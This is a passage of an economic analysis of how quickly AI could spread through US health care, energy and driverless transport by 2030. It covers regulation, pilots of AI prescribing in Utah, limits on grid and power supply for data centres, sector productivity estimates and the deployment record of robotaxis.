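Better selection of drug targets might matter more than speed. In the same model, about 12 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Phase II has the lowest pass rate of the three trial stages, at 34 percent. If AI chose targets well enough to raise that to 50 percent, the same number of trials would produce almost one and a half times as many drugs. There is little sign of this improvement so far. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that about 40 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase II, which is close to the industry's usual rate, but the sample was small. Those molecules also came from older AI systems, so molecules designed with today's systems may have a different pass rate.

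### Who has to permit it

Congress exempted some medical software from device regulation in 2016. One condition is that the software advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency neither defined that phrase nor changed its reading of the law, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains, so developers depend on the FDA continuing not to enforce the rules. The FDA still oversees software that replaces clinical judgment or influences urgent care, as Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled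 Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) notes.

These rules make it easy to sell AI that a doctor supervises and much harder to sell AI that works alone. Supervised AI can spread widely, but each use saves less because the doctor still has to check the reasoning. The extreme scenario relies mostly on AI that works alone, which in clinical work would need either a great many clearances or a different law. The law could change, and when Martin Makary announced the changes as FDA commissioner, he said the agency was developing a new framework for AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). However, in *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation*, Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues (2025) placed most health care AI at the lower levels of their capability scale.

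The European Union has postponed its rules for medical AI but has not dropped them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave makers of high-risk systems more time to comply with the EU's AI Act. Industrial machinery is exempt from the act's direct requirements, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, but medical devices are not. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, regrets this in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) and gives the new deadline for medical devices as 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make the existing device rules the main framework for medical AI, so a manufacturer planning a product for 2029 can't yet be sure which rules will apply.

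Uncertainty about the rules can slow the adoption of even lightly regulated AI tools. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that many European providers have put off using AI scribes, although these might well count as low-risk.

### AI that prescribes

American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for an experiment, and in January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the head of the state's medical licensing board learned of this from the news, and that 11 board members later asked the state to halt it. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*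 (Associated Press, 2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with its recommendation 91 percent of the time. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two approved. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious 31 percent of the time. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, and the state has begun an independent review. Seven months into the programme, doctors were still checking the AI's decisions.

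Renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is much easier than choosing one. Utah took on the harder task in the autumn of 2026 by allowing an app from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the app offers adults only creams and similar treatments, excludes severe acne, and must choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case later. In the last stage, physicians check a 10 percent sample. The programme can advance only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95 percent of the time and no patient suffers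 serious harm.

This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it would change a national system slowly. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own requirements but not federal ones. She also asked whether the acne app is a medical device that needed FDA review before it started. Some other states are passing laws to reserve medical licences for humans, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

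It is unclear who pays when such a system makes a mistake. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. In a second pilot, for psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce says patients keep all their legal remedies. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company bears a doctor's responsibility, mostly because the question has not been brought to them. In an ordinary hospital, the doctor who signs is probably liable, so a careful doctor will repeat the AI's work and the hospital will save very little.

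### Who pays

American insurers mostly pay a fee for each visit, test or procedure. A hospital that buys AI to read scans faster can bill for more scans, but one that buys AI to make visits unnecessary loses the fees for those visits. Doctors who charge for an appointment before they renew a prescription have a financial reason to dislike what Utah is doing, though they may also be right about the risks. Brookings' *Harnessing AI for economic growth* (2025) notes that doctors largely control how care is delivered, and that someone has to persuade them and hospital managers that they will benefit financially from a new technology.

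Payers can change this. In 2020 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for software that spots likely strokes. In December 2025 it announced a ten-year experiment called ACCESS, which pays providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions rather than for each service. An AI system that replaces visits makes money for the provider under such a contract. If ACCESS works and private insurers copy it, this obstacle could weaken considerably, though probably not much before 2030.

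### Access to patient records

The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), is less of a barrier to using AI than many people think. A hospital may share records with a company that helps it treat patients or send bills if the company signs a contract to protect the records. But to train a new product on them, the company generally needs the patients' permission or must use records that no longer identify the patients.

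A bigger practical problem is that one patient's history may be spread across the systems of several clinics, hospitals and pharmacies. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic's AI should be required to have access to a patient's existing record before it renews a prescription, and compared this with what human doctors usually know when they renew one. That is the right comparison, since a doctor on a telehealth call often has little more than the patient's word. But it also means that physicians who agree with the AI's decision may be relying on the same incomplete information.

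Europe is trying to make health data easier to share through legislation. The European Health Data Space regulation has been in force since March 2025. From March 2029, it will require member states to exchange patient summaries and prescriptions, and will let researchers and companies apply to use most kinds of health data. Member states will also have to exchange scans and laboratory results from March 2031. European developers may eventually have better data than American ones, but too late to change much by 2030.

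### Hands-on care

The United States has about four million home health and personal care aides and over three million registered nurses. The 2030 scenarios count nurses as cognitive workers, which is generous, because hospital nurses do plenty of charting but also turn patients, dress wounds, put in drips, and have to be on the ward at night whether or not the charting is done. A ward needs a minimum number of people within reach of the beds, and some states set that minimum by law. So even if AI saves each of ten nurses half an hour a shift, the hospital may not be able to use those five hours to have one fewer nurse for part of the day.

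### The case for faster change

This could be too pessimistic, because health care is short of staff nearly everywhere. Most counties in Utah have too few mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate care, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. An AI system that treats people who would otherwise go untreated doesn't displace any staff, so professionals should resist it less, and the fair comparison is with no treatment.

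Patients also use AI on their own. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Insurers don't pay for these conversations, and licensing boards can't easily stop them. They may already be replacing some doctor visits or causing others, but researchers can't yet separate the two effects in the data.

Poorer countries have the strongest reasons to adopt AI early. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers in 2030, mostly in those countries. In a 2025 study of almost 40,000 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without one. These results are more persuasive than exam scores because they come from real care in ordinary clinics. However, the study did not find that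 patients recovered noticeably better, and a correct diagnosis helps only if the clinic has the medicine. Gains like these matter for forecasts of world output but have little bearing on the American scenarios for 2030.

Staff shortages increase the potential effect of AI in US health care, and I expect them to matter most in mental health and rural primary care. But hospitals were already short of doctors when they introduced AI scribes, and most of the time saved did not go to extra appointments.

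### Would better health appear in GDP?

Much of AI's benefit to patients would not appear in measured output. National accounts measure the services that doctors and hospitals sell, adjusted for changes in price, and mostly leave out whether patients get better. A mammogram counts the same whether it finds a cancer or misses it. If earlier detection spares a woman months of chemotherapy, measured output falls because she receives less treatment.

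Better health raises GDP by letting people work more, but many of the patients who would gain most have retired. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2002 that the increase in Americans' lifespans over the twentieth century was worth about as much to them as the growth in everything else they consumed. AI could therefore do a great deal of good in medicine even if it adds almost nothing to the growth forecasts below.

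### An estimate for 2030

The author inferred the ranges below and states them in the terms that Korinek and colleagues use for the whole economy. No study has measured them, and Brookings found too little evidence to forecast productivity in health care.

| Health care and social assistance, start of 2030 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, m | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
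| Gain per use, a | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Share of the sector's work done with AI, m × d | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| Saving on the sector's labour costs, m × d × a (log) | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Addition to economy-wide TFP | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.46% |

The central value of m is based on the assumptions that records, messages, scheduling, billing, test results and treatment decisions account for about 45 percent of the sector's pay, and that AI will be able to affect a little over half of that. Rules and habits lower d, not m. If d was 10 percent in mid-2026, as Korinek and colleagues assume for the whole economy, reaching 30 percent by 2030 would require an adoption speed of 0.39, which is between the speeds in the modest and substantial scenarios. Reaching the high figure for d would require a speed of 0.57, and is plausible only if records systems come with AI switched on and regulators follow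 Utah's example.

The gain per use is the hardest quantity to estimate. Measured as the fall in the logarithm of the work required, it was 0.33 for writing notes with the emergency doctors' scribes and 0.58 for reading mammograms in the Swedish trial, but the comparison of 3,442 physicians implies only about 0.04. A central value of 0.25 allows for supervision and for saved time that produces no extra care.

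The last row assumes that the sector's pay is about 6.5 percent of GDP. The central saving of 0.019 lies between the modest scenario's economy-wide average of 0.012 and the substantial scenario's 0.054. Even in the high case, which assumes favorable values for all three inputs, the saving is less than a third of the extreme scenario's average of 0.24.

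## How fast can energy systems change, and how much do they limit AI?

Power companies, mines and oil producers make up about 3 percent of American GDP, so even if they adopt AI quickly, they can't add much to the total. But they also supply the electricity that AI needs in every other sector, and a shortage would hold those sectors back.

### What AI does for energy companies

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments, gives examples of AI already at work in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). A model in Chile forecasts wind power up to 15 percent more accurately than the previous industry standard, which helps the grid use more of it. In eight European countries, software adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can cut demand by 2 gigawatts (GW) when power is short, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. American utilities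 use AI to monitor more than 10,000 transformers for signs of failure. C3.ai, which sells the software, claims that this significantly reduces outages.

It is hard to work out from these examples how much money AI saves. A better wind forecast lets a grid operator keep fewer gas plants on standby, but standby is a small part of the cost of electricity. The IEA describes most successes so far as individual case studies, and Brookings, which studied electricity as one of four industries, declined to estimate the effect on productivity. The IEA thinks the world could save 13.5 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 percent of what it uses now, if everyone adopted existing uses of AI. Most of that saving would come from users of energy, such as cars, lorries and steelworks, rather than from the companies that supply it.

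Energy workers report that AI saves them about 1 percent of their hours, which also suggests a small effect so far. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites data on the use of Anthropic's Claude that cover 7 percent of a gas plant operator's tasks.

Office work in exploration and permitting suits AI better. AI can interpret seismic surveys and draft environmental reviews, although an oil company still has to drill a well to find out whether the survey was right. Many grid operators are also adopting AI to study requests for new connections, according to the American Public Power Association.

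### Why control rooms change slowly

In August 2003 alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realise their lines were going down, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people. Congress then made reliability standards mandatory, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. A manager who lets AI switch lines by itself therefore accepts a small chance of an enormous loss. The saving in wages would be tiny, because only about 10,000 Americans work as power dispatchers.

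Developers also struggle to get the data. Records of outages, demand and equipment condition sit in separate old systems, and security rules restrict what utilities may share about their networks. Open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In the agency's survey, energy companies most often named a lack of digital skills among their staff as the greatest barrier.

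The way regulators pay utilities can also favor equipment over software. Suppose a utility can spend $100 million on a new substation, or $10 million on software that makes the substation unnecessary. Regulators usually let shareholders earn 9 to 10 percent a year on the money they invest in equipment. If shareholders put up half the cost of the substation, they earn about $5 million in its first year. If the utility buys the software as a running expense, it typically recovers the $10 million but earns no profit. The utility therefore has a reason to build the substation, even though customers would be better off with the software.

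This incentive is weaker where generators compete, as in Texas, because they keep what they save. Shortages may also weaken it, since a utility that can't build a new line for years has more reason to get extra capacity from its existing ones. In 2025, Buenaventura and colleagues placed AI in energy at the lower levels of their capability scale, but saw the first attempts at sustained autonomous operation. Software that advises operators will probably spread well before software that replaces them.

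### How much electricity data centres will use

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. (One gigawatt of capacity running all year produces 8.76 TWh.) Data centres would then use about 3 percent of the world's electricity, but their share of American electricity is much higher.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8 percent of American electricity by 2030, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. They use about 4.5 percent now, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives a range of 9 to 17 percent in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). If total American electricity use is about 4,900 TWh in 2030, the laboratory's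 central figure equals about 580 TWh, three times what data centres use today.

Local shares can be far higher. In *Powering Intelligence*, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues expect data centres to take 39 to 57 percent of Virginia's electricity by 2030.

The IEA also models a "Lift-Off" case in which people adopt AI faster. Data-centre capacity in that case is only 7 percent above the central case in 2030, but 38 percent above it in 2035. The agency thinks stronger demand would add little capacity this decade because there would not be enough equipment and grid connections to meet it. The memory used in AI chips is also in short supply, and the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

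### From application to operation

| Step | Recent wait |
|---|---|
| Power plant, from request to signed connection agreement | Over 3 years (median) |
| Power plant, from request to operation | 4.8 years (median) |
| Gas turbine, from order to delivery | About 5 years |
| Transformer, from order to delivery | 2–3 years |
| Data centre, construction | 1–2 years |
| Data centre, grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |

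A company that wants to build a power plant must ask the grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether the lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades the company must pay for. At the end of 2025, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting, more than the total capacity already installed in the United States. Most of them will never be built. Of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020, developers had completed 13 percent and withdrawn 75 percent by the end of 2025, the American Public Power Association reports from Lawrence Berkeley data. Even after developers sign a connection agreement, withdrawal rates exceed 40 percent.

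The queue is getting shorter, but that doesn't necessarily mean more power. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, cut its queue from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*). It did so largely by closing the queue to new requests and tightening its rules, and more than 200 GW of projects have since qualified for the first round of its new process. The shorter wait is a better sign. Plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that started up in 2025 (Interconnection.fyi, 2026, *Queues Are Healing*).

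AI could shorten the studies, but even if it made them instant, a typical project would still take around two years to build. A gas plant also needs a turbine, and one ordered today would arrive around the end of 2031. Nearly all the large gas plants that will run by 2030 must therefore already have their turbines on order. Manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year and are expanding, but American buyers alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025.

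Developers can build solar farms and batteries without waiting for turbines. About 536 GW of the capacity in the queue has a draft or signed connection agreement, most of it solar and storage. If developers complete 60 percent of that, and the plants run for a typical number of hours, they will produce about 600 TWh a year. That exceeds the growth in data-centre demand in Lawrence Berkeley's central estimate, roughly 390 TWh, but factories, cars and homes will also need more electricity. Solar power also needs storage or backup to serve a data centre at night.

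Long transmission lines take the longest to permit. The SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona spent about 17 years in planning and permitting before construction began in 2023. Some of that time went to paperwork that AI could have drafted in a day. But the military also objected to a route near a missile range, state regulators rejected the project in 2018, and the developers had to change the route. This supports Dourado's view that opposition causes more of the delay than paperwork does.

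Builders also need electricians, whose apprenticeships usually last four or five years. Apprentices work while they learn, so the shortage of electricians slows construction without stopping it.

A data centre takes much less time to build than to connect to the grid. By the end of 2024, large electricity users in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, had requested 63 GW. By January 2026 requests had passed 230 GW, while the state's highest demand ever was 85 GW. Many of these requests are speculative, so the grid operator has to guess how much to build.

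Federal regulators have tried to speed up grid connections for large electricity users. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for these connections, but the orders did not themselves change any rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). In November the grid operator PJM proposed to study new power plants and data centres together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) described the rules as more fragmented than ever.

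### Ways round the queue

About a third of planned American data centres are meant to generate their own electricity, mostly with gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre without a grid connection needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to be as reliable as the grid, because turbines break down. With less reliable turbines, the electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60.

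Developers can afford expensive on-site gas power. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, or about $9,000 a year if the owner spreads the cost over five years. Paying $200 per megawatt-hour for electricity instead of $60 adds about $860 per kilowatt a year, less than a tenth of that. The owner would lose far more if a finished data centre had no power. The main limit on on-site gas is the supply of turbines, and the IEA expects it to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data-centre capacity to 2030. Satellite images from February 2026 showed no construction at sites with three-quarters of the planned capacity the IEA could track.

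Flexible demand could do more, because power companies build for the few hottest and coldest hours of the year and much of the grid is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25 percent over the year, equivalent to 22 hours at full power. A data centre could make these cuts by running on batteries or postponing training runs. The estimate leaves out local limits on transmission, so the usable amount is smaller, but even half of it would cover a large part of the growth that forecasters expect.

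Grid operators are starting to offer such terms. FERC has approved a service of this kind in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. But in October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off large users that had not brought matching generation, partly because the plan intruded on states' powers, as Howland reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

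Texas takes a similar approach to new power plants. It requires only local upgrades before connecting them, and reduces their output when lines are full. It connects plants about two years faster than the rest of the country, according to a bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Much of the delay elsewhere therefore comes from rules that a government could change within the decade.

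China shows how fast a country can build when its planners, grid companies and manufacturers want the same thing. In 2024 it added about 430 GW of generating capacity, mainly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50 GW. Relative to each country's existing capacity, China built roughly four times as fast. It also makes most of its own transformers and solar panels, while tariffs make Chinese ones expensive for American buyers.

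### Replacing plants and adding them

A gas plant typically lasts 30 to 40 years, a solar farm about 30, and a nuclear plant 60 or more. If the average is 40 years, owners replace about 2.5 percent of the fleet each year. With a retirement rate $r$ and total capacity growing at a rate $g$, the share of the fleet that is new after $t$ years is:

$$1 - \left(\frac{1-r}{1+g}\right)^t$$

After ten years, new plants make up 22 percent of the fleet if it doesn't grow, and 64 percent if it grows 8 percent a year. Long lifetimes are therefore a serious obstacle to replacing old power stations with a better kind, but not to producing more electricity. Keeping an old plant open is among the quickest ways to increase supply. In May 2025, just before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to keep running.

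### How much electricity would the extreme scenario need?

The answer depends mostly on how much power AI itself uses, and there are two ways to estimate this.

One way to estimate AI's electricity demand is to start from the work it does. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all American work in 2030, or about 84 billion hours a year. The IEA estimates that an AI agent uses about 50 watt-hours to reason through a moderately complex task in several steps. If an hour of human work takes ten such tasks, AI needs 42 TWh a year, under a quarter of what American data centres use today. If it takes a hundred tasks, because agents work in teams and check one another, AI needs 420 TWh, slightly more than the growth in Lawrence Berkeley's central forecast.

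The other approach is to start from the capital. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the capital stock grows by 56 percent more than it would without AI, and they say most of the extra is computing equipment. American businesses own roughly $35 trillion of equipment, buildings and software, so 56 percent is about $20 trillion, five times the global investment in data centres that the IEA expects from 2026 to 2030. At $45,000 per kilowatt, that would buy 440 GW of data centres, which would use about 1,850 TWh. But chips are improving. If they deliver 35 percent more computation per watt each year, and capital in the model is measured by what the equipment can do rather than what it costs, the same extra capital would need about 650 TWh.

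The rest of the economy would need more electricity as well. The assumption here is that each extra 1 percent of GDP takes 0.5 percent more electricity. The IEA's estimates of how AI-driven growth would affect energy demand imply about 0.7 worldwide, but less in rich countries, where services supply much of the growth. Efficiency gains might not lower this figure. He and colleagues estimate that full adoption of AI would save some energy in commercial buildings but increase its use in factories and freight, because cheaper production and transport lead people to buy more of both. (They had to borrow their assumptions about this response from studies of other technologies.)

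With 32 percent extra GDP, the assumption gives 660 TWh on top of today's total of about 4,300 TWh. Ordinary growth of 1 percent a year adds another 150 TWh over three and a half years. The table compares the resulting growth rates over that period with some of the fastest expansions on record.

| Electricity supply | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970–80 | 15% |
| **Extreme scenario, AI power from capital, today's chips** | 15% |
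| China, 2000–10 | 12% |
| United States, 1940–44 | 12% |
| **Extreme scenario, AI power from capital, improving chips** | 9% |
| United States, 1950–73 | 7.5% |
| **Extreme scenario, AI power from work done (higher estimate)** | 7% |
| World, forecast for 2027 | 3.8% |

The forecast for 2027 comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. American electricity demand has recently grown by only about 2 percent a year.

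These requirements are probably somewhat too high for such a short period. If the extra GDP were all software and services that needed no more electricity, the lowest figure would fall from 7 percent a year to about 4 percent. The United States could plausibly manage that with flexible demand, delayed plant retirements and the solar farms already under contract. Forecasters have also underestimated solar power many times. But 9 percent a year would mean expanding electricity supply faster than in the post-war boom, starting now, even though turbines are sold out for about five years.

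Power is therefore likely to limit the extreme scenario before 2030, mainly by restricting investment in data centres. There will probably be enough electricity for AI to do 30 percent of the work, but almost certainly not enough for $20 trillion of data centres built with today's chips. Even if chips improve, the scenario needs about as much power as EPRI's highest projection for 2030. On this evidence, 32 percent of extra GDP is a less believable upper limit than the 21 percent the scenario gives when capital responds much less.

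After 2030 the equipment shortages should ease as manufacturers finish new factories. Economic growth of 15 percent a year would then require about 7.5 percent more electricity each year on the same assumption, a pace the United States sustained for more than two decades after World War II. Growth of 30 percent, as in GATE, would require 15 percent more electricity each year. The Soviet Union managed that in the 1930s and South Korea in the 1970s, but each ended the decade producing only about 1 percent as much electricity as the United States does now. No country has sustained that pace with a grid as large as America's, and doing so would probably require robots to do much of the building.

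### An estimate for 2030

The ranges below cover energy companies only as users of AI. They are judgements from the evidence above, not measurements.

| Utilities, mining, oil and gas, start of 2030 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, m | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gain per use, a | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Share of the sector's work done with AI, m × d | 2% | 6% | 18% |
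| Saving on the sector's labour costs, m × d × a (log) | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.081 |
| Addition to economy-wide TFP | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The central m is based on the assumption that engineering, planning, trading, customer service and office work account for half of the sector's pay, and that AI will be able to affect 60 percent of that work. Because energy workers report small time savings, d probably starts at about 5 percent, half the figure for the whole economy. Reaching the central d by 2030 would take an adoption speed of 0.45, a little below the substantial scenario's, and reaching the high d would take 0.73, about the same as the extreme scenario's. The central a is 0.25, the same as for health care, because people will check the AI's work in both sectors, but there is less evidence for this value in energy.

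The last row is small because the sector's pay is only about 0.6 percent of GDP. The row leaves out savings on fuel and equipment, which matter more in energy than in most industries. If better forecasts and maintenance cut the sector's costs, excluding purchases from other industries, by 2 percent, they would add 0.06 percent to economy-wide TFP, more than the labour saving in the high case.

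## How quickly could driverless vehicles take over transport?

The 2030 scenarios leave out driving, but it is a good test of how long a technology takes to spread once it works. The public has been able to pay for rides in driverless cars since 2020, and regulators have kept detailed records of what has happened since.

### From a desert race to a taxi service

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered just over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a course with junctions and traffic. Google hired several of the engineers and in 2009 started its own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

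Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, but did not open its San Francisco service to everyone until June 2024. Its main rival in San Francisco, General Motors' Cruise, lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors gave up on driverless taxis in 2024.

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*), up from 400,000 in February. A September breakdown of its fleet from Bloomberg adds up to a little over 3,600 vehicles, more than half of them in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

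Tesla has grown faster from a much smaller base. It had aimed for 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 only about 20 were running without an employee on board, according to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！*. By 17 November Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on its register, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Many of the Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. At the end of November the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, and riders had spotted 518, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Miles driven are a better measure than registrations, and in late October Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

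According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese operator, had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the same three months. Pony.ai, another Chinese company, ended 2025 with more than 1,100 robotaxis.

Driverless lorries are several years behind. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one driving in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an employee back in the driver's seat as an observer, because the lorry's manufacturer asked it to. By January 2026 its lorries had driven about 250,000 miles without a driver. America's articulated lorries together cover that distance in less than a minute. Aurora planned to have more than 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026.

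### How safe are they?

Waymo's safety record on city streets is very good. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had three crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo calculates that average drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82 percent less common. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal safety regulator, and it publishes a list of them so other researchers can repeat the work. The cars also injured 93 percent fewer pedestrians, which can't be explained by the cars often being empty and so having fewer people inside to hurt.

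Baidu's founder, Robin Li, similarly claimed in November that Apollo Go is about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026).

Evidence like this requires an enormous amount of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo, which has the largest fleet in the country, passed that distance only in the middle of 2026. It had driven 300 million miles by late October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). A new company, or one that changes its software so much that old miles no longer count, would have to start from zero.

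Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, and the company's recent trouble has been on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every state for the second time in a year, after changes it made following similar incidents in May didn't solve the problem.

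### What forecasters expected a decade ago

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015: full autonomy in about two years | Tesla first carried the public without an employee on board in January 2026 |
| Ford, 2016: cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a taxi service by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides driverless within five years | Almost all still had a human driver five years later |
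| RethinkX, a think tank, 2017: 95% of US passenger miles in driverless electric taxis by about 2030 | Under 0.01% in 2026 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million rides a day, by about 2022 | A little over 70,000 rides a day in late 2026 |

Forecasts of when a working driverless service would exist were wrong by a few years, or eight in Musk's case, but forecasts of how much people would use it were wrong by far more. Waymo had a working service in 2020, two years later than it forecast, and six years after that it provides about 7 percent of the rides it expected.

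Sceptics made mistakes too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote at the start of 2018 that driverless taxis able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within a limited area would not arrive before 2032, but San Francisco had them by 2024. The most accurate forecast in 2018 would have been that the technology would arrive in the early 2020s and then remain rare for years.

### Getting from one city to the whole country

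Entering a new city has become much quicker. Google's cars began testing around Phoenix in 2016, and a driverless service opened there four years later. Waymo announced its Tampa service in November 2025, began admitting riders gradually at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and opened it to everyone on 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*), less than eleven months after the announcement. Extending an existing service is quicker still. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

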